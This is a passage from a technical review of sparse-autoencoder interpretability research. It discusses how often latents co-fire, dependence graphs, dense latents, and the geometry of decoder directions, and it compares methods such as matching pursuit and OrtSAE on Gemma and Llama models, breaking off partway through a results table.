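The Jaccard index is highest for the independent pair because it doesn't correct for the overlap expected by chance. φ is nearly the same for the other two pairs, even though in one the child never fires without its parent and in the other the two rare latents usually fire separately.

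One-sided dependence like that between the parent and child occurs in practice. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that learns a graph of parent and child latents. One child has three parents, and all three are active on more than 90% of the child's firings. But the child is active on only 11%, 38% and 5% of the parents' firings. For rare latents, φ is roughly the geometric mean of the two conditional probabilities, so it would be about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 for the three pairs. Together, the three parents predict the child much more specifically than any one of them does, which a pairwise measure cannot show.

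Two latents that both fire mainly in biology texts can easily co-occur more often than chance would predict across a whole corpus, because they share a topic. This becomes more likely as the unit of text gets longer. Winnicki and colleagues count a latent as present in a sentence if it fires strongly enough on any token, then build separate graphs for the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook. They first remove generic latents, such as those for punctuation, which would otherwise connect to almost everything. Latents for "lung" and "oxygen" might never fire on the same token but still both appear in every chapter on breathing.

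Researchers often then cluster the graph. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much knowing whether one latent fired on a sample reduces uncertainty about whether another did, and divides this by the geometric mean of their entropies. It links the top 1% of pairs, then applies the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many internal links, and finds 814 clusters of at least four latents.

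Such clusters are useful for exploring a dictionary, but the number of links in the graph is not evidence of dependence. Keeping the top 1% of pairs would give a dictionary of 20,480 latents about 205 links per latent even if all the latents were independent. Finding out how many links are real requires repeating the procedure after shuffling each latent's values separately.

### Clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

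Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom studied these clusters in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a post from December 2024. They asked what fraction of latents people should interpret in groups, and whether the subspace that a group spans is ever a better unit for analysis, or possibly intervention, than a single latent. They used the Jaccard index to build co-firing graphs for autoencoders of several widths, and inspected the groups of strongly linked latents.

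In many clusters, the latents jointly represented something that varies along a scale or combines several properties. In GPT-2 small, one cluster tracked the position of a token within a web address. In Gemma 2 2B, another cluster had a separate latent for each day of the week, plus a shared latent whose activity depended on whether the token began with a space. When the shared latent and a day latent were both active, each was about half as strong as the day latent was alone. The latents are therefore dependent in strength as well as timing, and φ would not measure the dependence in strength.

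Other groups of latents were active where the language was ambiguous. Their graphs usually had links between nearly all the latents, while groups that combined properties more often had one central latent linked to several others. The shape of the graph is not a reliable way to classify a group, since one web-address group combined properties without a central latent.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that the latents were largely interpretable one at a time, even within clusters. According to the less favourable talk two months earlier, people could interpret only some of the shared subspaces by looking at latents separately. These conclusions are compatible if the first is about individual latents and the second is about what they represent together. For example, a latent for "Monday" is easy to label, but a position in a web address may be spread over several latents whose individual labels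 don't mention it.

Clusters became smaller and less common as the autoencoders got wider, so Clarke and colleagues think co-firing is mainly a property of small dictionaries with coarse latents. The talk suggested feature splitting as the likely reason. But splitting can shrink clusters even when the latents remain just as dependent on each other.

Suppose latents A and B each fire on 1,000 tokens out of a million and share 500 of them, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. A wider dictionary then splits B into ten narrower latents that each fire on 100 tokens and share 50 with A. A still fires on half of each narrow latent's tokens, and the two still fire together 500 times as often as chance predicts. However, the Jaccard index falls to 0.05 and φ falls from 0.50 to 0.16. If the graph only included links with a Jaccard index above 0.1, this cluster would disappear.

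Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries, and absorption would have a similar effect. Smaller clusters are therefore not good evidence that wide autoencoders have found more independent features.

### Direct and indirect dependence

Two latents may be correlated only because both depend on something else, like the earlier latents for accented letters and articles in French text. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* tries to separate direct links from indirect ones of this kind. For each latent i, it finds the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

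average of (zᵢ − Σβⱼzⱼ)² + λΣ|βⱼ|

where the sums run over the other latents. This sparse regression is called LASSO, and "nodewise" means that each latent, or node of the graph, gets its own regression. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the others become links. If the dictionary has a latent that fires with strength 1 on all French text, the best prediction for the accent latent is half that latent's value. The article latent adds nothing to the prediction, so there is no direct link between accents and articles.

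Regressing on every other latent would take too much computation, so the method first shortlists candidates according to where they fire. It then repeats the analysis on resampled data and compares the results with a null case with no real dependence.

An early trial of the method, on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B, shows why the comparison with shuffled data is necessary. Over 30 resamples, 204,609 links appeared at least once, but about 196,000 would have appeared in shuffled data. Of these 204,609 links, 57,047 appeared at least twice, compared with about 2,000 expected from shuffled data, and only 302 appeared in all 30 resamples. The links that appeared at least twice cover about one in 150,000 of the possible pairs of latents.

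The paper applied the method to Gemma Scope autoencoders on general web pages (FineWeb) and on text about biology relevant to weapons (WMDP-bio). The graphs were sparse, stable under resampling and modular, meaning that the latents formed groups with more links within them than between them. Many neighbouring latents had related meanings. Some of the structure appeared in both collections of text and some in only one. Neither the cosine similarity of decoder directions nor the raw correlation between latents explained the graphs well.

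*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents by co-firing and found that the groups corresponded to regions of similar decoder directions, most closely when co-firing was measured with φ. This need not conflict with the regression results, because large groups can occupy different regions even if cosine similarity is a poor guide to which latents within a region are directly linked. The raw correlations that define the groups also include all the indirect links that the regressions try to remove.

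A missing link between two latents is weaker evidence of independence than a link is of dependence. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, which introduced the nodewise method, relies on the fact that two variables in a multivariate normal distribution are conditionally independent, given all the others, exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. Latents are zero on most tokens and never negative, so they are far from normally distributed, and a missing link means at most that one latent does not improve a linear prediction of the other.

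The method would miss the dependence among A, B and C in the earlier example. Every pair of them is uncorrelated, so all the regression coefficients would be zero. Screening could also have excluded real neighbours before the regressions began.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits an Ising model to the latents' on/off patterns, as Garrigues and Olshausen did for images. The model separates direct links between latents from the effect of their individual firing rates. The weights between latents are positive when several latents jointly represent a curved family of activations, and negative when each covers its own part of the curve. An Ising model doesn't assume normality, but it has only pairwise weights.

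### What a sparse graph implies

Even if every missing link reflected real conditional independence, a sparse graph would not mean that the latents were nearly independent as a set. Suppose 1,000 latents form a chain in which each is directly linked only to its neighbours. Each fires on 1% of tokens and shares half of its firings with each neighbour. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs (0.2%) are directly linked, and the other 99.8% are conditionally independent given the remaining latents. Yet the total correlation, which here is the sum of the mutual information across the links, is about 25 bits, almost a third of the latents' summed individual entropies of 81 bits.

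The mean absolute φ over all pairs in this chain is about 0.002. Levinson measured a similar average in the GPT-2 large dictionary. An average this small can't rule out strong dependence, though the similarity doesn't show that the real dictionary contains such a chain.

A sparse graph still helps someone interpret a particular latent. If the graph is right, a few neighbours contain all the information that the rest of the dictionary has about when that latent fires. But multiplying the separate probabilities of 1,000 latents to get the probability of a whole pattern could still be badly wrong, because even a few links per latent add up across all 1,000.

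### Text, network or autoencoder

Latents can fire together because of the text, the network or the autoencoder, and counting how often they do so doesn't distinguish between these causes. French articles and accented letters occur in the same documents whatever model processes them. The network can add dependence, for example by computing one feature from another. The autoencoder can then change the dependence through absorption or composition.

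The easiest way to test whether a correlation between latents depends on the text is to measure it on different text. A correlation that appears on web pages but not on biology papers evidently does, though the network may also process the two kinds of text differently. Even how often a single latent fires can vary a lot between collections. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for language-specific latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in their language. Two such latents for the same language would be strongly correlated in a multilingual corpus, but perhaps not at all in text from that language alone.

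One can test whether the autoencoder affects which latents fire together by training several designs on the same activations and running the same text through them. Any difference in co-firing must then come from the autoencoders. Similar co-firing across designs is less informative, because designs with similar sparsity penalties may all absorb the same features.

Testing whether correlated latents are causally linked requires an intervention. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked correlated latents in different layers of GPT-2 small, then switched off some of the earlier ones to see whether the later ones changed. The correlations often matched causal links, but not always. Correlation between latents in the same layer is no better evidence of a causal link, since neither latent is computed from the other.

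### Dense latents

Some latents fire so often that they overlap with nearly every other latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The paper's figures imply that the autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has about 105 dense latents. On average, at least ten of them fire on each token, and any two would fire together by chance on at least 1% of tokens.

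Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents were an accident of training, as people had suspected. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't make dense latents go away.

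This is strong evidence that the network's activations contain something dense, but the autoencoder still affects how the latents represent it. Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. Sun and colleagues compare each latent with every other latent, multiply the encoder and decoder cosine similarities for each pair, and use the largest product as the latent's score. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

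The likely reason is that a latent cannot be negative. If the network stores a quantity along one line and that quantity can be positive or negative, the autoencoder needs one latent for the positive values and another for the negative values. Dorrell also derives such pairs from the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. If each latent in a pair fires on 30% of tokens and they never fire together, their φ is −0.43. This dependence comes from the autoencoder splitting one quantity between two latents, so it does not show that the network has two competing features.

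Sun and colleagues found that dense latents serve several functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. The sentence and paragraph latents tend to be correlated because full stops and line breaks are correlated in the text. Near the end of the network, some latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.

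A less expected group of latents, mostly in the middle layers, seems to track the current subject. One pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair and had a second model judge whether the output fitted the examples on which either latent had fired. The second model could not tell in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The meaning of these latents therefore seems to depend on the context, although they could also represent some general property that is hard to describe.

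Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They point out that because dense latents fire together so often, the autoencoder may have found the right subspace but the wrong directions within it. The recovery theorems require features to occur in enough different combinations for the same reason. Some dense latents could also be noisy sums of many sparse features, and removing the dense latents' subspace before retraining would not necessarily reveal this.

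### Dependence across tokens

Latents also depend on earlier tokens. The sparsity penalty treats each token separately, but the subject-tracking latents fire over long runs of consecutive tokens, so the trained codes are not independent over time. Lubana and colleagues argue that treating tokens as independent still causes problems. They measured the local dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they can vary. In both language models they examined, it rose steadily with position in the text, but TopK allows the same number of active latents at every position.

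They proved that if this number is no larger than the local dimension, an autoencoder with low reconstruction error must use different latents for some activations that are very close together. Different latents then represent different parts of one continuous region, which makes them negatively dependent. This dependence comes from the sparsity limit rather than from the text.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a new part. It imposes sparsity and assumes independence over time only in the new part. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as BatchTopK.

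Lubana and colleagues also separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow changes and 0.54 for the fast ones. The predictable part of the new method scored 0.75 for the slow changes, and its codes were more similar within a story event than between events. Standard latents therefore contain some information about the wider context, but they mostly follow what changes from one token to the next. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of the new method may not be independent over time either.

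Runs of firing also make co-firing counts vary more by chance, because neighbouring tokens are not independent observations. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 1% of a million tokens, so that they would be expected to fire together on 100 tokens. If the firings are scattered at random, the standard deviation of that count is about 10, and 160 co-firings would be very strong evidence of dependence. But if each latent fires in runs of 50 tokens, the standard deviation is about 58, and 160 would be unremarkable. Shuffling tokens one by one destroys these runs and makes chance overlaps look significant. A better null case shifts each latent's whole sequence of values by its own random amount, which preserves the runs but breaks their alignment with those of other latents.

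## Are the learned directions close to orthogonal?

How often latents fire together does not determine the angles between their decoder directions. In trained autoencoders, two latents picked at random usually have nearly orthogonal directions. But the average latent also has a neighbour whose direction is much closer to its own than expected by chance, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

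### What 2,304 dimensions allow

The main experiments in *OrtSAE* use autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries. The Welch bound limits how close to orthogonal that many directions can be in 2,304 dimensions.

The bound comes from the average squared cosine over distinct pairs of directions. The dot products of n directions of length one in m dimensions form an n × n matrix. This matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so the squares of its entries add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, so the average is at least (n − m) / (m(n − 1)). The largest squared cosine is at least as large as this average, so the coherence of this dictionary must be at least 0.0205, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees.

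Random directions nearly reach this limit for a typical pair, because the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 0.0208. But each direction has 65,535 others, and its cosine with the nearest one is on average about 4.3 standard deviations from zero, or about 0.09. The largest cosine among all 2.1 billion pairs is about 0.13.

The table compares these calculations with the averages for trained autoencoders in *OrtSAE*. The last column is the squared cosine, the share of a direction's squared length that lies along its nearest neighbour.

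| Dictionary | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Angle | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.02 | 89° | 0.04% |
| Random directions | 0.09 | 85° | 0.8% |
| BatchTopK | about 0.35 | 70° | 12% |
| ReLU with L1 | about 0.55 | 57° | 30% |

These averages count only positive cosines, so nearly opposite pairs, like those among the dense latents, do not raise them.

This crowding would barely change the mean absolute cosine over all pairs. Suppose the 65,536 latents form groups of ten, with a cosine of 0.35 between any two latents in the same group and random directions otherwise. Every latent then has nine close neighbours, but only about one pair in 7,300 is in the same group, so the mean is 0.017, practically the same as for random directions.

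In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) compare trained dictionaries with a looser limit. They derive it from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving their distances. By their formula, n directions in m dimensions can have a coherence of √(20 ln n / m), which is 0.31 here, more than twice the coherence of random directions. They find that public autoencoders often exceed even this limit, and conclude that the decoders may be unreliable.

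That conclusion goes too far, because two near-duplicates among thousands of latents are enough to exceed the limit. The lemma also shows only that well-separated directions exist, and a language model might not use them.

### Families and shared parts

Latents that share a component have similar directions. In the earlier example, the directions for "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" had a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two child latents that have absorbed the same parent can be just as similar.

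*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports many groups of related latents in autoencoders for embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Each group, called a feature family, has a broad parent latent and several narrower children. In astronomy, children typically fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In computer science, the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family with a clear meaning. However, O'Neill and colleagues built the families from co-firing, so they do not by themselves show that members of a family have similar directions.

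Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They introduced the meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. From the 49,152 directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, they learned 2,304 "meta-latents", with an average of four meta-latents active per direction.

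The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, far more than it would for random directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction, though training the 2,304 directions would raise that somewhat.

Many of the parts made sense. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of "Rugby" included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

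Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a smaller autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This makes it less likely that the parts are an accident of compressing the decoder. But the smaller autoencoders have the same sparsity constraints and are more prone to hedging, so their latents may not be basic units either. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained. The result is therefore good evidence that directions share parts, but weaker evidence about what those parts are. Levinson's training penalty is based on this method.

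### Features with several dimensions

Directions can also lie close together because one feature needs more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found a group of latents in GPT-2 that reconstructs the days of the week as points around a circle. No single direction can represent a circle. Two orthogonal directions could if latents could be negative, but an autoencoder may instead cover the circle with many latents that each fire on a short arc.

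Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reproduced this tiling with L1 autoencoders trained on points around a circle. Four evenly spaced latents have directions that are orthogonal or opposite. With eight, neighbouring directions are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, and with 24 the cosine between neighbours is 0.97. The loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until the circle had dozens of them.

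Extra latents help for the same reason that composition lowers the L1 penalty. One latent that points in the same direction as an activation can represent it with a smaller total coefficient than two latents on either side of it.

Suppose a feature's values cover a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the L1 coefficient is λ. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that, for any number of dimensions, a set of d orthogonal directions is not a minimum of the loss. Adding directions keeps lowering the loss until they are spaced roughly λ/t apart, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1) latents. If t is ten times λ, a three-dimensional feature takes about 100 latents, up to a constant factor. Experiments in the same paper show that TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders, which don't all use an L1 penalty, also spread a circle, a sphere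 or a helix over tens to hundreds of latents.

The proof assumes that the feature always has the same strength, and Michaud and colleagues found that this assumption matters a great deal. When strengths varied between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. That is enough for one latent at each end of each axis, so no two latents have to point in similar directions.

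The encoder's threshold is a likely reason. Suppose a latent fires when the activation's dot product with its direction exceeds 0.483. It then fires on activations of strength 0.5 within 15 degrees of its direction, and on activations of strength 2 within 76 degrees. A single threshold therefore cannot keep a latent to a narrow arc at every strength. The proof in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* uses the best possible code for each input, so it does not include this limitation.

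Dense tiling should leave many latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine close to 1. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Cosines were generally well above the random level, but few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. They checked these latents in only one dictionary, which had about 262,000 latents. Every such neighbour there was dead, meaning it never fired on 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the pairs could be left over from earlier tiling.

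So dense tiling probably doesn't produce most of the close neighbours. A coarse tiling, with cosines around 0.5 or 0.7, would be much harder to distinguish from a family of related latents. In an autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1, more latents had almost identical neighbours, but Michaud and colleagues note that these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

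### Should related concepts be orthogonal?

The usual argument for orthogonality is that it limits interference between active concepts, so a network that stores many unrelated concepts should keep their directions nearly orthogonal. *OrtSAE* extends this argument to autoencoders. Composition and absorption both produce directions with high cosine similarity to each other, so penalizing that similarity should discourage both.

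This argument has a gap, because directions may be close for other reasons. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) argues that concepts in a hierarchy have a different geometry. It builds on work by Park and colleagues, who found that parent and child concepts tend to occupy orthogonal subspaces, while concepts at the same level often overlap.

A child feature's direction can be orthogonal to its parent's because here it represents only what distinguishes the child. For example, activations for apples, bananas and pears might all contain a "fruit" direction, plus a different offset for each. The offsets can all be orthogonal to "fruit", but if they have equal lengths and sum to zero, they must be 120 degrees apart, so their pairwise cosines are −0.5.

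Costa and colleagues call this pattern conditional orthogonality. Each concept has a level in the hierarchy, and

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are at different levels

with no condition on concepts at the same level. In one respect this is stricter than near-orthogonality, because it requires cosines of exactly zero between levels, even for unrelated concepts. The levels would also have to divide the available dimensions among themselves. It is more plausible as a description of a single hierarchy than of a whole language model.

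On both views, a child latent at 45 degrees to its parent, as in the simple absorption example, is a fault, but two siblings with a cosine of 0.5 are a fault only if all concepts should be nearly orthogonal. We therefore cannot tell how much is wrong with a dictionary from an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.35 unless we also know which latents are close to which.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's result on hierarchies implies that the data may not determine the angle between the parent and child directions. If it doesn't, choosing to make them orthogonal is partly a convention.

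### Matching pursuit

To look for conditionally orthogonal concepts, Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE, the matching pursuit autoencoder that appeared in the earlier comparisons. An ordinary encoder reads all latents from the activation at once, whereas MP-SAE picks them one at a time:

1. Subtract a bias from the activation and call the result the residual.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and pick the latent with the largest.
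3. Multiply that latent's direction by the dot product. Add the result to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
4. Return to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.

After step 3, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just picked, so the next latent has to capture a different part of the activation. For example, suppose a parent has direction (1, 0, 0) and its two children have directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The children are orthogonal to the parent but have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. If the parent is present with strength 3 and the first child with strength 2, the activation is (3, 2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 3, 2 and 1.2, so an encoder that used these directions without a threshold would wrongly activate the second child. MP-SAE picks the parent first, which leaves a residual of (0, 2, 0). It then picks the first child, which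 reduces the residual to zero.

MP-SAE is less accurate when overlapping siblings occur together. If the children have strengths 4 and 5 and the parent is absent, MP-SAE first assigns the second child a strength of 7.4, then assigns the first child 2.56. This leaves a residual of length 1.92. The residual is orthogonal to the first child's direction but no longer to the second's, because the procedure guarantees orthogonality only to the most recently chosen direction.

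In a synthetic test with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children but preserved the overlap between siblings. Matryoshka autoencoders kept parents and children separate but made siblings point away from each other. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child separation and the sibling overlap when that overlap was weak or moderate, but not when it was strong.

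On four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other designs with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues also measured overlap with the Babel function, the largest total of absolute cosines between one direction and a fixed number of others. MP-SAE's directions overlapped more than those of standard autoencoders across the whole dictionary, but less among latents active on the same input.

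This distinction is useful because two close directions interfere only if they are active together. But the low overlap among active latents is weak evidence about the network, since MP-SAE tends to avoid directions similar to one it has just picked. The results on GPT-2 small are also less encouraging than those from the synthetic test, since Cao and colleagues found more absorption with matching pursuit than with TopK. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchies, not as a generally better autoencoder.

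### A different way to measure angles

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, question whether the ordinary angle between activations is meaningful. A language model computes its output probabilities from Wᵀh, where h is the final activation and W is a fixed matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with A⁻ᵀW leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between activations. Hu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary dot product, which defines those angles, has no special status.

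The argument is strongest for this last step. Many models, including Gemma 2, have normalisation layers that divide an activation by a quantity proportional to its ordinary length, so an arbitrary A would change what those layers compute.

Hu and colleagues replace u·v with uᵀSv. For activations, S is the inverse of the average of xxᵀ over many activations x. Multiplying by S shrinks directions along which activations are usually large and stretches the others. Suppose the average squared value is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. Then S has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 but a cosine of 0 under the new measure. Conversely, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal in the ordinary sense but have a cosine of −0.98 under the new measure.

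In models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, ordinary angles between the activations for unrelated names were centred away from 90 degrees, and the new measure moved the centre to 90. But this shift follows almost entirely from the algebra. If S is computed from the same data, the average squared length of an activation becomes exactly m, while the average inner product of two independently drawn activations is less than 1. Typical cosines will then be close to zero for almost any high-dimensional data.

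The same problem affects decoder directions, for which S is (DDᵀ)⁻¹. The earlier pair, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), has an ordinary cosine of 0.6. S turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), the detector that gave 1 on the first direction and 0 on the second, so the pair is exactly orthogonal by the new measure. Any set of linearly independent directions that spans the space also becomes orthogonal. This changes the readout, but adding the second direction to an activation still moves it 0.6 along the first.

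Cosines tend to be small under the new measure, even with more directions than dimensions. If all the directions have the same length under this measure, their root-mean-square cosine equals the Welch bound. This holds for any dictionary, even one that contains every direction twice, so that each latent has a neighbour with a cosine of 1.

Hu and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders and found that almost all pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal by the new measure. They also report a "stability" score of 99.7% for Gemma 2 2B, based on the coherence condition for unique codes. But the score uses a quantile over random pairs instead of the largest cosine, so it leaves out the closest 0.3% of pairs. In a dictionary of 36,864 latents, each latent could have nearly 100 neighbours among those pairs.

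The autoencoders also reconstructed 99.9% of the variance, far more than usual. However, Hu and colleagues trained them on about 20,000 activations per layer, one for each name. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries therefore had more latents than training examples and could have reconstructed the data well by memorising much of it.

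## What does it cost to make the directions orthogonal?

If the model's own features are not orthogonal, an orthogonal dictionary must lose some accuracy or sparsity. The earlier pair of features has directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the dictionary keeps the first direction, its second must be (0, 1). When feature 2 occurs alone with strength 5, the activation is (3, 4). The true dictionary represents this with one latent of value 5, while the orthogonal dictionary needs two, with values 3 and 4, which raises the L1 penalty from 5 to 7. If only one latent may fire, the best reconstruction is (0, 4), which loses 9 of the activation's squared length of 25, or 36%.

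*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when the directions are orthogonal and have length one, the best code with K latents keeps the K components of the activation with the largest squares and drops the rest. The proof also shows that orthogonality splits the loss into separate terms, one per latent, so an encoder can set each latent without considering the others.

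The dictionary can turn both directions outwards from the true ones by the same amount. Each then ends up 18 degrees from its feature, and a single latent loses 10% of that feature's squared length. The table gives this loss for each case.

| Cosine between the true directions | One direction kept, loss on the other | Both turned, loss on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.35 | 12% | 3% |
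| 0.6 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 14% |

The losses grow roughly with the square of the cosine, so removing small overlaps costs almost nothing and removing large ones is expensive.

Exact orthogonality also limits a dictionary to as many latents as there are dimensions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect, using vectors of 64 numbers that describe places on the Earth's surface. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active, explained 97% of the variance, while the first 16 principal components, which are orthogonal, explained 70%. This comparison overstates the loss from orthogonality, because principal component analysis uses the same 16 directions for every input, and an orthogonal dictionary could pick the best 16 of 64 each time. For language models, researchers mostly add a penalty that discourages overlap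 without forbidding it.

### Till's proposal

Till suggested such a penalty in February 2024, in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, as a remedy for composition. The simplest version adds up the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs of decoder directions. Till also proposed a test of the idea. The penalty should make reconstruction much worse if the true directions are not close to orthogonal, but if they are, the autoencoder should find features it had missed because combinations had taken up the space. Till warned that too strong a penalty could hide true features that are somewhat aligned, and suggested penalizing close pairs heavily and distant ones lightly.

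A commenter tried this on a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. The penalty combined the mean cosine, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine and the largest cosine. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 to 0.828 at an L0 of about 18, so the dictionary became slightly worse on both measures. If a perfect score is 1, the reconstruction shortfall grew by about 12%. Cosine similarities clustered around 0.05 and 0.3. The commenter guessed that 0.05 was about the lowest value possible for a dictionary of this size, which is plausible because the Welch bound is 0.043. Nobody in the discussion explained the peak at 0.3.

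Another commenter pointed out that composition can survive an orthogonality penalty. Suppose features A and B have directions (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the decoder bias is (0.5, 0.5). Latents for "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither" can then all be orthogonal or opposite to each other. A penalty on positive cosines would be zero for this dictionary, although none of its latents represents A or B. But exactly one latent has to fire on every input, including those with neither feature. If each feature is present 20% of the time, L0 is 1, compared with 0.4 for separate latents. A sparsity penalty therefore favors the composed latents only when the features are common.

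The main practical obstacle was computation, because the number of pairs of latents grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Commenters suggested keeping a list of each latent's nearest neighbours and updating it occasionally.

### How OrtSAE works

The method in *OrtSAE* avoids comparing all pairs by using random groups. At each training step, it shuffles the latents and divides them into K chunks, C₁ to C_K. The penalty is

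L_orth = average over chunks of [ average over i in C of ( max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )² ]

where the maximum is over the other latents j in the same chunk. In other words, each latent pays for its nearest neighbour within the chunk, and the square makes close pairs much more costly than distant ones. The rest of the loss is the ordinary BatchTopK loss, and the penalty enters with a weight of 0.25.

With 65,536 latents and chunks of 8,192, each step compares an eighth of all pairs. The chunk size is fixed, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it. Any given pair shares a chunk about once in eight steps, or about 30,000 times over roughly 244,000 training steps. Random chunks also spread the penalty over several neighbours, since a latent's closest neighbour is usually in a different chunk. This helps because crowding is not limited to single pairs. A commenter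 on Till's post found that in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, even the 100th-nearest neighbours were closer than those of random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens of web text. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 between 25 and 130. A faster version computes the penalty only at every fifth step and multiplies its weight by five. It took 361 minutes to train, compared with 325 for BatchTopK and 373 for Matryoshka. Using more, smaller chunks cut the training time to 340 minutes but separated the directions less well. The average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.10 with 4 chunks and 0.20 with 64.

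### What OrtSAE gained and lost

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using layer 20 of each and an L0 of 70.

| Model and design | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition rate | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
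| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama, ReLU with L1 | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
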